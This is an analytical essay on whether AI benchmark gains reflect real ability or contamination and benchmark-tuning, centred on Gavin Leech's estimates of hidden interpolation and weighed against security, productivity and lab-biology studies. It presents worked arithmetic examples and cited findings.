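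When asked how they knew, the employee said they didn't work on pretraining but had looked into the matter a year earlier, after outsiders claimed to have detected a canary string. A canary string is a unique piece of text that benchmark builders put in their files so that developers can find and remove those files. The employee had read the internal documents and talked to the lead engineer.

An employee has an obvious interest in denying deliberate cheating, and outsiders can't check the denial. But it is more believable because the same person volunteered that Google DeepMind does "hill climb" on notable benchmarks, meaning that it keeps adjusting models to raise those scores, and that some overfitting probably results. Denying deliberate cheating is still much narrower than denying benchmaxxing, and defences against copied test data would do little about reworded test questions.

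Someone who ran evaluations at OpenAI objected that Valentine had written "bullshit" when he meant "narrow". This person thought the evidence for large gains in maths and tightly defined coding tasks was overwhelming, but that the public evidence for gains on broader, fuzzier tasks was weaker.

Other users had a different experience from Valentine's. An employee of a market research and consulting firm wrote that in about six months, AI tools had gone from the subject of a one-hour training session to automating around half of the firm's work for $50 per person a month. Both kinds of testimony warrant some caution. *AI in 2025* cites a METR study in which experienced programmers became less productive with AI tools, and concludes that even skilled people are terrible at predicting how much AI helps them.

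### The same field a year later

In March 2026, a reader asked Valentine whether he still saw similar results. Someone who appears to be Valentine replied, "Completely different", and called the flaws the team was finding with OpenAI's latest Codex models "crazy".

Other evidence from computer security points the same way. According to LWN's *Firefox*, Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found. Firefox's developers wrote that they hadn't come across any type of flaw that people can find and the model can't. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, released its 2026 version two months later than usual, and Willison (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the large number of security issues that people had reported with AI's help.

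Leaked answers can't easily explain these results, because Firefox's developers hadn't known about the flaws. Practice on similar flaws surely helped the models, but finding hundreds of new ones in a heavily scrutinised browser is the work that Valentine said they couldn't do.

The pattern isn't uniform. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a penetration tester weighing the sceptics' arguments notes that Mythos found only one low-severity bug in cURL, a popular tool for transferring data, while Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks saw the opposite. The number of flaws a model finds also depends on how many are left to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports tests of 50 models by the security firm Forescout. In 2025, 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research and 93% failed to develop an exploit,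 a program that takes advantage of a flaw. In 2026, all completed the research tasks and half produced working exploits. Forescout sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in the result.

None of this shows whether the scores of early 2025 were inflated. The models may have been improving steadily, but not yet enough to improve a security scanner. Or the scores may have indicated an ability that only later models had. Either way, Valentine's experience isn't good evidence about the models of late 2026.

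### Leech's 35%

Gavin Leech, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the consultancy Arb, has tried to put numbers on the sceptical case. In *AI in 2025*, he divides apparent progress into four parts:

- real gains in general ability;
- growth in hidden contamination;
- benchmaxxing;
- "usemaxxing", which means using reinforcement learning to master a small set of narrow tasks.

He considers 25% for each of the four parts reasonable, with low confidence. Without evidence to separate the parts, anyone would give them roughly equal shares. Another version of the essay adds a fifth part, deliberate cheating by people, and gives each part 20%, so the share for real general ability depends partly on the number of parts.

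In the same month, Leech (2025) estimated more specifically, in *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?*, that 35% of the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to 2026 is due to hidden interpolation. Interpolation here means answering a question by drawing on very similar ones in the training data. It is hidden because the similar questions are semantic duplicates, which developers can't easily find. The index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so hidden interpolation would account for about 5 of those points, and the other 10 would still be a lot of progress.

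Leech, in *Estimating the effect of semantic duplicates of test data*, explains that benchmark scores could be rising because models generalise further from what they have learned, or because the growing training data contains close matches for more and more of the test questions. No developer can afford to have a language model search some 40 trillion tokens for such matches. Leech adds that private tests have the same problem, since a short unpublished question may still match something in a large enough corpus.

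A simple model shows what one would have to measure. Suppose a share $c$ of a benchmark's items have close matches in the training data, and a model solves a fraction $a$ of those items and $b$ of the rest. Its score is

$$c\,a + (1-c)\,b$$

Suppose that over two years $c$ grows from 0.2 to 0.6 and $b$ from 0.3 to 0.4, while $a$ stays at 0.9. The score rises 28 points, from 42% to 70%. If only $b$ had grown, the score would have risen 8 points, which leaves 20 for interpolation. But if only $c$ had grown, it would have risen 24 points. So interpolation accounts for either 71% or 86% of the gain, depending on which change we count first, even though every number in the example is known.

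For real models, nobody outside the companies knows any of these numbers. An estimate for the index would need them for dozens of benchmarks and several generations of models, most of which have secret training data. The Olmo 3 study provides some of them, but only for one open model and a handful of tests. It also found that training on duplicates improved performance on unseen items from the same benchmark, which makes $a$ and $b$ harder to separate.

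The index's points may also represent unequal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that all measures of AI capability have this problem. Suppose the index rises by 20 points and the last 7, or 35%, come from interpolation. If each of those 7 points represented twice as much ability as each earlier point, interpolation would account for 14/27 of the gain in ability, or 52%.

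Leech's proposal includes an experiment that could measure part of the effect in closed models. Researchers would write a large set of new questions, publish half of them, and wait for developers to train models on them. They would check statistically whether a model had been trained on the published questions, then test it on the private half. The team asked for $47,000 for the initial work and raised nothing. Two of its members, Ari Spiesberger and Juan Vazquez, became the first and second authors on the Olmo 3 study.

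Leech doesn't seem to have published a revised estimate. He had posted the 35% estimate on Manifold, where people bet play money on questions, and asked whether he would put the share above 25% at the end of 2026. Traders gave this a 24% chance in December 2025, according to an early copy of *Does hidden interpolation explain >25% of AI progress?* (2025), and 43% by May 2026. The odds come from about eight traders forecasting one person's opinion, so they are almost no evidence of the share itself.

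Programmers objected to a different claim of Leech's, that AI was much more impressive than a year earlier but "not much more useful". One replied that this dramatically understated the change in their work, and compared that single year to the field's 40-year move from assembly language, in which people write out a processor's individual instructions, to a modern language like JavaScript. Another reader pointed out that a tool becomes useful only when its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so steady progress can suddenly start to matter. This would also explain Valentine's change of mind.

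Leech agreed that coding was an exception, and the essay now reads "not proportionally more useful". He still thinks most of the year's gains came in areas that developers had explicitly optimised for, such as coding and vision.

### Three studies of people using AI

He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 software developers and found that pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, had reached 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large change in real work, and leaked test answers can't have produced it, but it looks small beside the rise from 33% to 97% on SWE-bench Verified.

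But the two numbers measure different things, so the gap isn't evidence of gaming. Benchmark tasks are clearly defined and graded immediately, whereas a developer has to decide what is worth changing and then wait for colleagues to review it. Counting pull requests could also overstate the benefit if AI leads people to submit more changes that are trivial or need more correction. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

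According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

A gap of that size can arise even if AI is every bit as good at coding as its scores suggest. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The total time falls to

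$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of what it was, so the same team can release 1.3 times as often. Design, testing and talking to customers take as long as before. Downloads may lag even further behind because users have only so much time to try new software. It's also possible that much of the extra code wasn't worth writing, and these totals can't distinguish the two explanations.

The same arithmetic may apply inside the AI companies. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast a few months later. These figures are one person's judgement. An overall speed-up of 1.6 times is compatible with AI doing some parts of the job many times faster.

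The remaining study, by Hong and colleagues (2026), is the furthest from software. It was a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 help novices with laboratory biology, and it found no significant difference on the main outcome. Random assignment makes this the cleanest design for measuring the effect of access to AI, and the result is a reason not to infer laboratory skill from high scores on written biology questions.

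Such a result can occur even if the models' progress is real. A model can give perfect advice to someone who then contaminates a sample, and a novice may not know what to ask. A trial can also miss a real effect. If it has 100 people in each group and 10% of those without AI succeed, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 25% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Models have also improved since mid-2025, so the trial can't show what current ones would do.

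### Is it enough to cover the common tasks?

Even if Leech is right that training mostly turns unfamiliar tasks into familiar ones, the gains may still be real. A commenter on Valentine's post suggested that finetuning might just be "unreasonably effective", so that models really do get better at whatever an evaluation covers when developers train them on it. An accountant whose software has learned to reconcile invoices doesn't care whether it could also learn to play chess. On this view, the "usemaxxing" quarter of Leech's division counts as real progress, which would double the real share to 50%.

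This is a reasonable position for anyone buying a tool for a specific job. It works less well for replacing a whole job, because most jobs include a few unusual tasks. Suppose a day's work has ten tasks, eight common and two unusual, and a model succeeds at 95% of the common ones and 30% of the unusual ones. It would get through the whole day without a failure only 6% of the time:

$$0.95^8 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.06$$

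If a person can take over the two unusual tasks, the model still saves most of the work. So a model that handles only the common tasks may be enough when somebody can spot the unusual ones and hand them to a person, but it may be nearly useless otherwise.

Leech is concerned with tasks that can't become common, above all research. He argues that if models generalise less than their scores suggest, people should expect less progress on those tasks. Some evidence already goes against this prediction. Models have solved open problems in mathematics, and Claude got much better at playing Pokémon in a public demonstration. A notice on the stream says that Anthropic never trained it to play any Pokémon game. However, progress at Pokémon depends heavily on the harness and on how many walkthroughs of the game a model has memorised.

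Leech had already addressed mathematics in December 2025, when he wrote that the research results so far were new implications of known facts and techniques, and so still familiar territory "in the broad sense". He conceded that this probably describes most mathematics. But if a new theorem counts as familiar, it's hard to say what result would prove him wrong, and a model that could do most of mathematics by interpolation would be extremely useful.

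Leech gives a more testable version of his view in *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a Pathways to Progress interview from February 2026. He advises people who hear a claim of superhuman performance to ask whether software can reliably check the answers. If it can, the claim is more plausible, because a developer can pay to run thousands of attempts and keep the best. He expects AI to heavily automate software engineering within three years, but not most other professions, which have far less of their context in digital form.

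Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* fits this prediction. It tentatively estimates that in March 2026, public models could complete half of a certain class of large, easily checked software tasks that would take people between a month and several years. The tasks would have to be much shorter for models to complete 90% of them.

Progress in software may spread to other areas, though. The practice environments for reinforcement learning are software, so a model that is good enough at programming could help build environments to train its successor on new tasks. Leech says he doesn't know whether that would be enough.
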